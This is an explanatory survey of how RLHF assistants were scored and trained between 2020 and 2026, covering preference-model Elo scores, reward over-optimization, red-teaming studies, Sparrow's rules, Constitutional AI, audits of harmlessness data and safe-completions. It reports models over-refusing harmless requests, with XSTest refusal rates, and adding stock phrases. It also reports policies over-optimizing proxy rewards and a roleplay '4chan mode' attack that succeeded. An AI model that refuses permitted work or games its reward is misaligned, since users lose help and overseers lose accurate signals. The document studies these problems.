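| Conversations | Judge | Basis of the Elo score |
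|---|---|---|
| Written earlier by other models, with one new reply added | Preference model | Average score |
| Labelers' conversations with the models being tested | Preference model | Average score |
| Labelers' conversations with the models being tested | Preference model | Choices between replies |
| Labelers' conversations with the models being tested | Labelers | Choices between replies |

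Each row changes one thing from the row above. Switching to the labelers' conversations closed a large part of the gap, which surprised the researchers. Using the preference model's choices instead of its average scores made little difference, so exaggerated score differences were probably not a major cause of the gap. This doesn't directly test whether labelers' preferences fit on a single scale. The remaining gap, between the last two rows, comes from the preference model and the labelers making different choices when comparing the same replies.

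Comparing models by human preference requires new judgments for every version of a model. To check the results without collecting more, Anthropic split its existing comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. It used one for RLHF and the other only to score the results. The two models' scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for RLHF gave higher scores. The gap was smaller with larger preference models.

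The split-data test can miss errors shared by both preference models, which were trained on data from the same labelers and started from the same kind of pretrained model. The researchers also limited replies to 32 tokens in this test, compared with 128 elsewhere, which left less room to raise scores by writing longer replies.

### The square root of KL divergence

For much of training, the preference model's score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the distilled model. Bai and colleagues argue that if training shifts a model's probabilities by a small amount $\delta$, the average score changes in proportion to $\delta$, but the KL divergence grows in proportion to $\delta^2$. The gain in score is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$.

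Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and one scores a point higher than the other. Giving the better answer 60% of the time raises the average score by 0.1, at a KL divergence of 0.020. Giving it 70% of the time doubles the gain to 0.2 but takes about four times the KL divergence, 0.082.

The lines for models of different sizes were also roughly parallel, so Bai and colleagues suggested that RLHF results from a small model could be used to predict how a large one would do. They also speculated that the straight line might be an upper limit on what RLHF can achieve at a given KL divergence.

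Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved an upper limit of this kind. It holds if very high scores are rare enough among the starting model's replies, roughly as rare as in a normal distribution. For scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ that do follow a normal distribution, the limit is

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}.$$

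For the best of 64 replies this gives $2.52\sigma$, not far above the $2.34\sigma$ in the table.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact formula for the best possible gain. The gain equals the strength of the KL penalty multiplied by the sum of two KL divergences, one from the starting model to the trained model and one in the opposite direction. They present this as a disproof of the square-root rule, which slightly overstates the result, because their formula reduces to exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ when scores follow a normal distribution. With other distributions the gain can depart from the rule, as it must in the two-answer example, where the average can never rise by more than 0.5.

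In experiments on safety and summarisation, rejection sampling came close to the limit, but PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm Anthropic had used, fell well short. Anthropic's straight line is therefore probably some way below what was possible.

### Over-optimization with a simulated labeler

Anthropic's straight line describes the preference model's score, which can keep rising after people stop seeing any improvement. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with summaries in 2020, but collecting enough human comparisons to measure the effect in detail was too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the human judges.

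They used InstructGPT's 6B preference model as a "gold" judge whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" preference models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a 1.2B assistant for the proxy's score and checked what happened to the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the gold score:

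$$R_{\text{best of }n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, but in both formulas $\beta$ measures how strongly over-optimization reduces the gain. For rejection sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is half of what it would be if the score had kept rising at its initial rate. At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, the gain is zero. The researchers chose the rejection-sampling formula using up to 1,000 answers per request, then tested it on up to 60,000.

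Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that larger preference models are more robust. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A 6B assistant gained less than the 1.2B one because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. Bai and colleagues had used a very small penalty and suspected it was unnecessary.

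Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the two vary equally, selecting for high proxy scores favors quality and luck equally. Half of the apparent gain is then real, and more selection never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

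The same rise and fall appears in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the rejection-sampling formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

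Gao and colleagues measured how far a proxy departs from a simulated labeler, which doesn't make the mistakes real labelers make. They say the main thing their experiments leave out is the gap between the simulated labeler's choices and what people really want. Anthropic's labelers rewarded links that didn't work, so a preference model that copied them perfectly would have done the same.

### How much more rounds and more data can add

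Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the value of fresh data. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new preference model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances simply add up, the final score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k).$$

Over $k$ rounds, fresh data therefore adds $\beta d \ln k$. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so the first few updates add the most.

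Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a 7B gold judge and a 410-million-parameter assistant. Over-optimization shrank with each round but was still present after four, and for most methods the gains diminished after three. The most reliable approach was to combine the comparisons from all rounds and restart the assistant from its original version each time, which is close to what Anthropic had done in 2022. When training continued from the previous round's assistant instead, the assistant often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization. These are very small models, but the result supports Anthropic's decision to retrain from the start.

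Simply collecting more comparisons of the same kind has a slower payoff. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ \text{KL})},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Once $\ln M$ is the smaller term, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimization. If we ignore the constants, going from 44,000 comparisons to 440,000 raises the ceiling by only about 10%.

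They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70B judge. For their smallest preference model, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so there is little evidence for the square root itself. The evidence that returns diminish quickly is much stronger, because a formula in which the gain grew in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%.

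The theory assumes that researchers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Anthropic's weekly updates violate this assumption, because each new model concentrates the comparisons on replies that earlier labelers would probably have liked. This may be why 44,000 comparisons from three batches were more useful than 44,000 from a single batch.

### The comparison with hired writers

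Anthropic also compared its models with people. It hired well-reviewed writers on Upwork, showed them some examples, and asked them to write nearly ideal conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers removed the assistant's last reply from each conversation and had the final HH model and the final helpful-only model each write a replacement. Labelers then ranked the two replacements and the writer's original reply.

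Labelers preferred the HH model's replies to the writers' replies 56% of the time (57% in the paper's summary), and they preferred the helpful-only model's replies to the writers' 51% of the time. These are leads over the writers of about 42 and 7 Elo points, which would put the HH model 35 points ahead of the helpful-only model. In the labelers' own conversations, however, the helpful-only model was ahead.

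Bai and colleagues presume that the order changed because the writers' requests differed from the ones labelers usually made. The paper kept its original ranking of the models and drew the writers' score as a wide band. Chance could also explain the change. If each win rate came from 400 independent comparisons, a difference of five percentage points between two of them would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

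The way the researchers picked replies may have helped the models a little. Each model wrote 17 replies, and the researchers used the one their HH preference model ranked in the middle. This excluded each model's best replies but also its worst, which real users would sometimes see.

Bai and colleagues doubted that one could infer much about real work from the result. They thought many of the writers' requests were "softball questions" that a model could easily handle, and that few people would get much practical value from the answers. One writer asked for everything the assistant knew about fracking, then wrote a reply that began by admitting they didn't know exactly how it works. The model's reply was longer and better informed, but a model can beat such an answer without being as useful as a skilled human assistant, and the researchers expected that theirs still fell well short of that.

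The models' mistakes were often easy to miss. When asked to correct a short text about a trip to the shop, the HH model corrected it well but then listed a "shop/shoppe" error that wasn't in the text. Its history of the word "gaol" had small errors that most readers would need a reference book to find. Bai and colleagues warn that once errors are this subtle, labelers no longer penalise them properly, and training no longer discourages them. As the researchers gained experience probing their models, they also found much plainer failures. When they asked whether five is greater than seven, the model said yes. When they objected, it gave a muddled reply that ended by calling five the smaller number.

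## 2022: helpfulness and harmlessness scored separately

An assistant trained only to be helpful will also help with requests it should refuse. In an April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues therefore gave each model two Elo scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, based on separate tasks. They trained their helpful-only models on helpfulness comparisons alone and their HH models on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

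A single score would have depended on how often labelers asked for something harmful. Suppose labelers prefer the helpful-only model in 60% of comparisons on ordinary requests and 30% on harmful ones. If one request in ten is harmful, the helpful-only model wins 57% of all comparisons. If half are harmful, it wins 45%, so the other model ranks higher even though neither model has changed.

### The harmlessness task

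For harmlessness, labelers did red teaming, which means they tried to make the model misbehave. They might ask for help planning a bank robbery or try to provoke toxic language. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm. At each turn, labelers picked the more harmful of two replies, which let them push an attack as far as possible. In an early version, they had to provoke harmful replies but pick the less harmful one, which confused some of them and led to errors.

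The helpful-only models scored higher on helpfulness than the HH models but were far easier to red-team. A harmlessness score, however, describes how a model behaves under attack. Someone who never asks for anything dangerous would mostly notice the difference in helpfulness, along with any refusals of innocent requests.

Anthropic also had fewer comparisons for harmlessness (44,000) than for helpfulness (118,000). Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons were between replies from the distilled model, and none included replies from RLHF models. The preference model therefore had few examples of a good reply to a harmful request.

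### What each kind of data taught the preference models

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between the two goals by training preference models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the share of harmlessness data rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other.

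A model that does worse than chance has learned a pattern that favors the wrong answer. This is easy to explain for a model trained on helpfulness, because it scores the more useful plan higher even when the request is for help with a robbery. It is harder to explain why a model trained on harmlessness would score the worse of two recipes higher, since withholding a recipe makes nobody safer. The model had presumably learned from red-teaming conversations that replies which do less are better, and had seen no ordinary requests that would show otherwise. This part of the conflict comes from training on one kind of request and testing on another.

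Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could do well at both. The researchers suggested that these models might first identify the kind of request and then score the reply accordingly. Larger models did better on both kinds of data and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture, perhaps because they were better at distinguishing the requests.

In another experiment, the researchers kept all the data and changed the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in training:

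$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{harmlessness}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$, the weight on harmlessness, from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter preference model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. If each of the 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons in the first two batches counts once before $\lambda$ is applied, this change raises harmlessness from 31% of the total weight to 82%. The accuracy figures measure how well preference models predict labelers' choices, not how much helpfulness an assistant loses, which also depends on how RLHF uses the scores.

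The researchers also tried to detect harmful requests without using a preference model. They measured how far a language model's internal representation of a request was from its representations of the helpfulness data. Given one helpfulness request and one red-teaming request, the best version rated the red-teaming request as farther from the helpfulness data about 85% of the time, without having seen any red-teaming data. With ten examples of harmful requests, this rose to 94%. A large model evidently represents the two kinds of request quite differently, so it shouldn't have to become less helpful with harmless requests to refuse harmful ones.

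### Why refusals scored so well

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's RLHF models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. They might recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues compared one such model's scores with those of the replies in the training comparisons. On harmful requests, the model scored near the top of the range, because training had pushed harmlessness too far. Its scores on ordinary requests were well within the range, so its helpfulness could still improve with more training.

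The likely reason is that harmlessness was much easier to learn. A model can score very well on harmlessness by recognising harmful requests and refusing them, whereas being helpful takes a different skill for almost every request. A model that refuses everything suspicious also has little left to gain on harmlessness, because a reply can hardly do less harm than a refusal.

The researchers wanted a better model, which they called a "hostage negotiator," that would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. A model could not learn this from their data. When a labeler picks the worse of two bad replies, the other becomes the good example, even if it also gives a robbery plan, just a less detailed one. The conversation then continues from the worse reply, so the assistant has already gone wrong by the second turn. The data therefore contain few examples of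 an assistant that responds well from the opening request onward.

Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of ordinary requests during RLHF, and planned to have labelers choose the best reply. The final HH model was still sometimes evasive. It said it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters when asked who the most beautiful person is, but it gave a full answer when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy. Changing the balance of training could produce models that avoided nearly every sensitive subject or models that almost always engaged.

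### Red teaming by model type and size

Later in 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues) analysed 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models, including the attacks that had supplied its harmlessness comparisons. The attacks covered four types of model, each in versions with 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. Labelers didn't know which model they were attacking. After each conversation, they rated from 0 to 4 how well they had succeeded in making it say something bad, and they reported success in about 35% of attacks. A preference model also scored every reply, and the researchers used the worst score in each conversation.

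| Model type | Labelers' ratings of their own success | Preference model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model with one example conversation | No clear trend with size | No clear trend with size |
| Model with the HHH prompt | About the same as the plain model | About the same as the plain model |
| Rejection sampling, using the least harmful of 16 replies | Hardest to attack | Least harmful overall |
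| RLHF | No clear trend with size | Less harmful as size increases, matching rejection sampling at 52B |

Ganguli and colleagues list as a main finding that RLHF models become harder to red-team as they grow. That trend appears only in the preference model's scores, which RLHF had trained these models to raise. The people attacking the models reported no clear trend with size. Each RLHF model had also learned from a preference model of its own size, so even a real trend might be due to better preference models rather than better assistants. The result for rejection sampling is more convincing because labelers and the preference model agreed on it, but the researchers thought those models were often harmless because they were evasive.

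The HHH prompt gave no clear protection, which surprised the researchers because it had reduced toxic output in their 2021 tests. Those tests used a fixed set of prompts, and a person who can change tactics after each reply is harder to resist.

Whether an attack succeeded was partly a matter of opinion. Three reviewers rated 500 attacks on the 52B model with the HHH prompt and 500 on the 52B RLHF model. Agreement between the reviewers and the original labeler was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49. Some judgments also needed expertise that the labelers may not have had. For example, it takes a chemist to tell working instructions for making methamphetamine from invented ones, which are much less dangerous.

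The attacks did not expose every weakness. When the researchers themselves asked the RLHF model to enter "4chan mode", named after a notoriously offensive web forum, it complied. They call this a roleplay attack and found none in their dataset.

### Sparrow's rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Sparrow, a 70B-parameter assistant that could search the web and show its evidence. They measured both helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not give harmlessness an Elo score. They split good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings.

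To measure the equivalent of helpfulness, labelers chose between Sparrow's answer and those of two prompted models, one that always searched and one that never did. The preference rate is the share of these choices that Sparrow won. It would be 33% if all three models were equally good, so it isn't comparable to an ordinary win rate. On an Elo scale, a model that wins half of its three-way choices against two equally strong opponents is about 120 points ahead of them, which corresponds to a win rate of 67% against either one.

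For harmlessness, the researchers gave each labeler one rule and asked them to make Sparrow break it. Sparrow did so in 8% of these conversations. Unlike an Elo score, this rate can be interpreted without comparing Sparrow to another model, although a more skilled or persistent attacker would presumably get a higher one. The rate is an average across rules, and training did not improve results on several of them, including those against insults, stereotypes and medical advice. Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support medical answers, and the researchers had limited data collection on some rules to protect labelers' well-being.

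DeepMind found the same conflict as Anthropic. Training for preference alone made the model's answers much more popular but also made it break more rules. Adding red-teaming conversations or a reward for following the rules reduced violations, and adding both worked best. The model trained with both was still much more popular than the prompted model. Glaese and colleagues plotted preference rate against violation rate to show which models offered the best trade-offs between the two.

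Labelers also judged the same conversations against the specific rules and against a general rule not to make harmful statements. Their agreement on whether the model had broken any specific harm rule was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, compared with 0.37 for the general rule, so some of the disagreement about harm came from the vagueness of the question. However, at least 19 of the 566 conversations in which labelers tried to make the model break the general rule contained harms that no specific rule covered.

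A model can cause harm by being willing to answer. When a question gave too little information for a fair answer, such as which of two people behaved badly, the trained model was less likely to say that it didn't know, and its answers tended to follow stereotypes. Sparrow's rule against stereotypes applies to single statements, so it doesn't cover a bias that only shows up across many answers.

### How Constitutional AI changed the meaning of "harmless"

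In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried to train an assistant that was harmless but never evasive. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons, but a language model made all the harmlessness judgments by applying 16 written principles, the "constitution".

Training had two stages. In the first, a helpful-only model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers and rewrote them. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, it recommended an app, then pointed out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally rewrote its answer to advise against hacking. The researchers used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and another language model chose the better answer in each pair according to a randomly selected principle.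 The researchers trained the preference model for reinforcement learning on these 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people.

Labelers then tested 24 saved versions of the models in 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. If these were spread evenly, each version took part in about 860 helpfulness and 680 harmlessness comparisons. If the choices were also independent, each score would have a standard error of about 12 or 13 Elo points. Because each conversation produced several choices, the actual standard error is probably higher, and a gap of 30 points between two versions could easily be due to chance.

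The paper gives the Elo scores only in charts. Its best-known chart plots helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical, with a line tracing each model through training, so up and to the right is better. The helpful-only model was more helpful and more harmful than the HH model, as in April. The constitutional models were significantly more harmless than either, and less harmful than the others at a given level of helpfulness. When a version reasoned step by step in judging answers, the resulting assistant was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful, though such slight differences may not be reliable.

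However, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues told labelers to prefer the less evasive answer when two answers were equally harmless, whereas in April labelers had judged only harm. The helpful-only and HH models were much closer together on harmlessness than in April, and the researchers believe this was because the new instructions penalised the HH model's refusals.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the HH model wins 40 of 100 comparisons because only the helpful-only model's answer is harmful. In the other 60, both answers are harmless, but the HH model's is evasive. If labelers choose at random in those 60, the HH model wins 70% of all comparisons and leads by 147 Elo points. If they prefer the less evasive answer in 40 of the 60, the same model wins 60% and leads by only 70 points.

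The same effect appeared during the HH model's training. Its harmlessness Elo score fell in the later stages, which the researchers attribute to growing evasiveness. They also trained a language model to predict how people would rate harm on an absolute scale from 0 to 4, and by that measure the HH model became steadily less harmful. The two results are compatible if, by then, the Elo score partly measured how well a model refuses.

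The new instructions were arguably a better basis for scoring, but they make the comparison with the HH model unfair. The HH model was trained using a preference model that had learned from comparisons made under the old instructions, which rewarded evasiveness, but labelers judged it under the new ones. The constitutional models had learned from rewritten answers that were rarely evasive. Every Elo score in the paper comes from tests with the new instructions, so the charts can't show how much of the constitutional models' lead came from causing less harm and how much from refusing more gracefully. Anthropic had also switched to labelers from another company, Surge AI, and improved its pretrained models, which is another reason not to compare the December scores with April's.

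The new method had a similar problem to the therapy problem. With too much training, the constitutional models became overly harsh or added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to red teaming. The models still learned a formula that scored well, even though a language model had replaced the human judges of harm.

### What was in the harmlessness data

Anthropic published its comparisons, and other researchers used them to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined what those models were learning from. They read about 4,200 of the harmlessness conversations and classified the replies that labelers had left as the less harmful option:

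- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model misunderstood the request, repeated it or wrote nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and counted as good examples only because the alternative was worse.

The researchers classified the conversations themselves, with one person reading each, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the pattern is what one would expect when labelers attack a model with no RLHF and pick its worse replies. It supports Bai and colleagues' explanation of why their models learned to refuse but not to negotiate. Some of the attacks weren't harmful, such as one labeler's question about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

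Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older models on the helpfulness data alone or on the full dataset. They tested the models on XSTest, a collection of unsafe requests and safe requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

| Model and training data | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large, full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
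| Pythia 2.8B, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B, full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The full dataset made all three models refuse more unsafe requests, but also many more safe ones. These figures probably overstate the problem for Anthropic's own assistants. In Anthropic's tests, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness had affected small preference models most, and none of these three had more than 2.8B parameters. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would count apologies for not understanding the question as refusals.

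GPT-2 refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words for some groups, such as Muslims and Jews, were more common in the red-teaming conversations, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness data. To test whether the models had learned to associate such words with harm, the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. GPT-2's refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe ones also fell, from 61% to 49%, so part of the improvement came from refusing less overall. OPT changed in the same direction, while Pythia refused slightly more safe requests.

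The audit also reviewed 100 influential papers that cite Anthropic's work. Half mention the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and these tend to treat it as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. Chehbouni and colleagues instead blame much of it on oversimplified goals and poor data. They accept that some conflicts are real, such as when a user asks for instructions on killing someone. A safe request that mentions an ethnic group poses no such conflict, but their experiments suggest that models learned from the data to refuse safe requests because of such mentions.

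### Two labels for the same answer

Another limitation of Anthropic's data was that each pair of replies had one label, for either helpfulness or harmlessness, depending on the task. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had labelers at Peking University's data partner judge every pair on both. Asked how to become a serial killer, for instance, a model might give one detailed answer and one refusal. A labeler can mark the detailed answer as more helpful and the refusal as more harmless without deciding which matters more.

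Labelers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness. When the researchers asked for a single overall preference between answers, agreement fell to 61.7%. A model trained on those overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels. Asking labelers to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness evidently adds disagreement, and people who later use the data can't see where the two conflicted.

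Labelers also marked each answer as safe or harmful, which deals with the problem of choosing between two bad replies. Comparisons alone fix only the differences between scores, so a preference model can't tell whether the better answer is actually acceptable. Dai and colleagues trained a "cost model" to give harmful answers scores above zero and safe ones scores below it. They then trained the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost under a limit:

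$$\max_\theta\, J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0.$$

Here $J_R$ is the average helpfulness score and $J_C$ is the average cost plus a constant that sets how strict the limit is. In practice, training subtracts $\lambda J_C$ from the helpfulness score and keeps adjusting $\lambda$, which rises when the assistant is too harmful, so that harm counts for more, and falls once the assistant is safe enough, so that training shifts toward helpfulness. This addresses the imbalance Anthropic had found, where training kept rewarding harmlessness after there was little left to gain.

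After three rounds, human judges put the assistant 364 Elo points above its starting model, Alpaca-7B, on helpfulness and 238 points above it on harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. The share of harmful answers on the test requests fell from 53% to 2.5%. The rise in both scores doesn't prove that the trade-off between them had disappeared, because Alpaca-7B was weak and often harmful, and so had plenty of room to improve on both. The same was true of Anthropic's starting model in 2022.

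Comparing the adjustable version with models trained using a fixed $\lambda$ is a better test. The researchers tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. The highest and lowest improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values did worse than the adjustable version, although GPT-4 judged these results rather than people. Better labels and a better training method therefore gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness to choose from, but the researchers still had to decide how much harm to allow.

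### Needless refusals in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still working on refusals of harmless requests in 2026. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program but contains an alarming phrase. Strengthening a model's refusals of harmful requests can make it refuse this one too.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces refusals of harmless requests to features of harmful requests that a model learns to treat as signals to refuse. Models were more likely to refuse harmless requests that were closer in meaning to these triggers, even after rewording. General harmless requests don't teach the model where the boundary is, so the paper proposes training on harmless requests that resemble the triggers. Anthropic's 2022 data lacked these, since its harmless requests were about recipes and holidays and its harmful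 ones were about slurs and crime.

The wording of refusals also affects how often a model wrongly refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training answers that give a standard refusal followed by reasons with answers that give only the reasons. Models trained with the standard refusal wrongly refused more requests. Even a neutral stock opening with no safety language led to more false refusals than the reasons alone. In another experiment with 256 harmful requests, the researchers added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 answers containing a chosen keyword, then tested the model on harmless requests with the same word. They conclude that repeated stock phrases may help a model link particular words with refusing. If so, some of the evasiveness of 2022 came from repetitive refusals rather than a conflict between goals.

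These remedies are for requests that only look harmful. They don't help with dual-use requests, where the same answer could serve a legitimate purpose or a dangerous one. For those, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) bases training rewards on the content of the answer rather than on whether the request deserves one. The method penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards any help that stays within the safety limits, including partial answers and safer alternatives. GPT-5, which used the method, was safer than the older o3 on dual-use requests and substantially more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. The two models differed in other ways too, but OpenAI also reports gains from controlled experiments. The method comes close to the "hostage negotiator" that Anthropic had wanted in 2022. Even with better labels, someone still has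 to decide how severe a risk must be to outweigh a useful answer.

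## 2020 to 2023: what the scores were taken to show about alignment

OpenAI and Anthropic collected these comparisons to learn whether they could align language models, which roughly means getting them to behave as people intend. Askell and colleagues call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that act as the user intends. They adopted the same three criteria and used labelers' preferences as their main measure.

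The researchers concluded that human feedback improves a model more than extra size does, that simple methods such as prompting work better on larger models, and that alignment training only slightly reduces large models' other abilities. They also concluded that behaving well is, in the words of Bai and colleagues, "just another capability". Evidence supports all four conclusions, but they are broader than the evidence.

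### Feedback and size

Training the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations a second.) Turning it into InstructGPT took another 60, less than 2% as much. Since labelers preferred even the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of request their customers made.

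That qualification matters. The researchers also ran their models on public datasets, where size counted for much more than feedback. These scores are out of 100, and the prompts contained no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 |
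| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| French to English translation | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 |

Feedback taught the small model to attempt what customers asked for, which GPT-3 often failed to do, but not to read or translate as well as a model more than a hundred times its size. Anthropic's results fit this, because RLHF added roughly the same number of Elo points at every model size. A developer who wants the best assistant therefore still needs both a large model and RLHF.

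### Simple methods on larger models

The main evidence for simple methods comes from the HHH prompt. Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 test questions on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer a model rated as more likely. The prompt raised accuracy and made it rise faster with model size. Larger prompted models did better even on the harmlessness questions, although none of the 14 conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

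The researchers found a similar pattern with toxic language when they had models continue 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt. Adding the prompt reduced toxicity, and for the toxic openings the reduction grew with model size, though it was large only at 13B. This is probably because larger models are better at picking up patterns from the text they are given, including the pattern of a polite assistant.

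Scores on the 200 questions don't distinguish better behaviour from greater ability. Askell and colleagues did not try to separate the two, and larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. The clearest example is honesty, where models scored higher than in any other category. The researchers found this a bit ironic because the same models made things up when people talked to them. Models could do well on many of the honesty questions by knowing which answer was accurate, but whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker knows, which a fixed answer key can't take into account.

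The advantage of size also depended on the test. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had people attack Anthropic's models and found that the prompt gave no clear protection at any size.

### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is a loss of performance on other tasks caused by training a model to behave as intended. Ouyang and colleagues explain that this loss matters because, if it is noticeable, it gives people a reason to use the version without that training.

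Prompting did little harm to the performance of Anthropic's large models. Askell and colleagues tested this on two programming tests, in which models write short Python functions. The HHH prompt made small models clearly worse, presumably by confusing them, but it helped the 13B and 52B models write better code. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that didn't depend much on model size. Changing the passage's formatting had a much larger effect.

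Bai and colleagues measured how RLHF changed models' average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. When the prompts contained no examples, RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the 13B and 52B models. With examples, the large models did about as well as they had before RLHF. The researchers estimated that the effect changed from harmful to helpful at roughly 10B parameters, and warned that anyone who studied only small models would have reached the wrong conclusion. They also noted that nearly all the comparison data came from 52B models and so may have suited large models better.

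RLHF improved the programming of large models already fine-tuned on Python and made small ones worse, even though the labelers' conversations contained almost no code. However, prompting the 52B code model without RLHF worked slightly better than RLHF. The gain therefore probably came from making the task clearer to the model, since neither a prompt nor these conversations would teach it much programming.

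OpenAI's results were less favourable. This table gives scores out of 100 for the 175B models:

| Test | Examples in the prompt? | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
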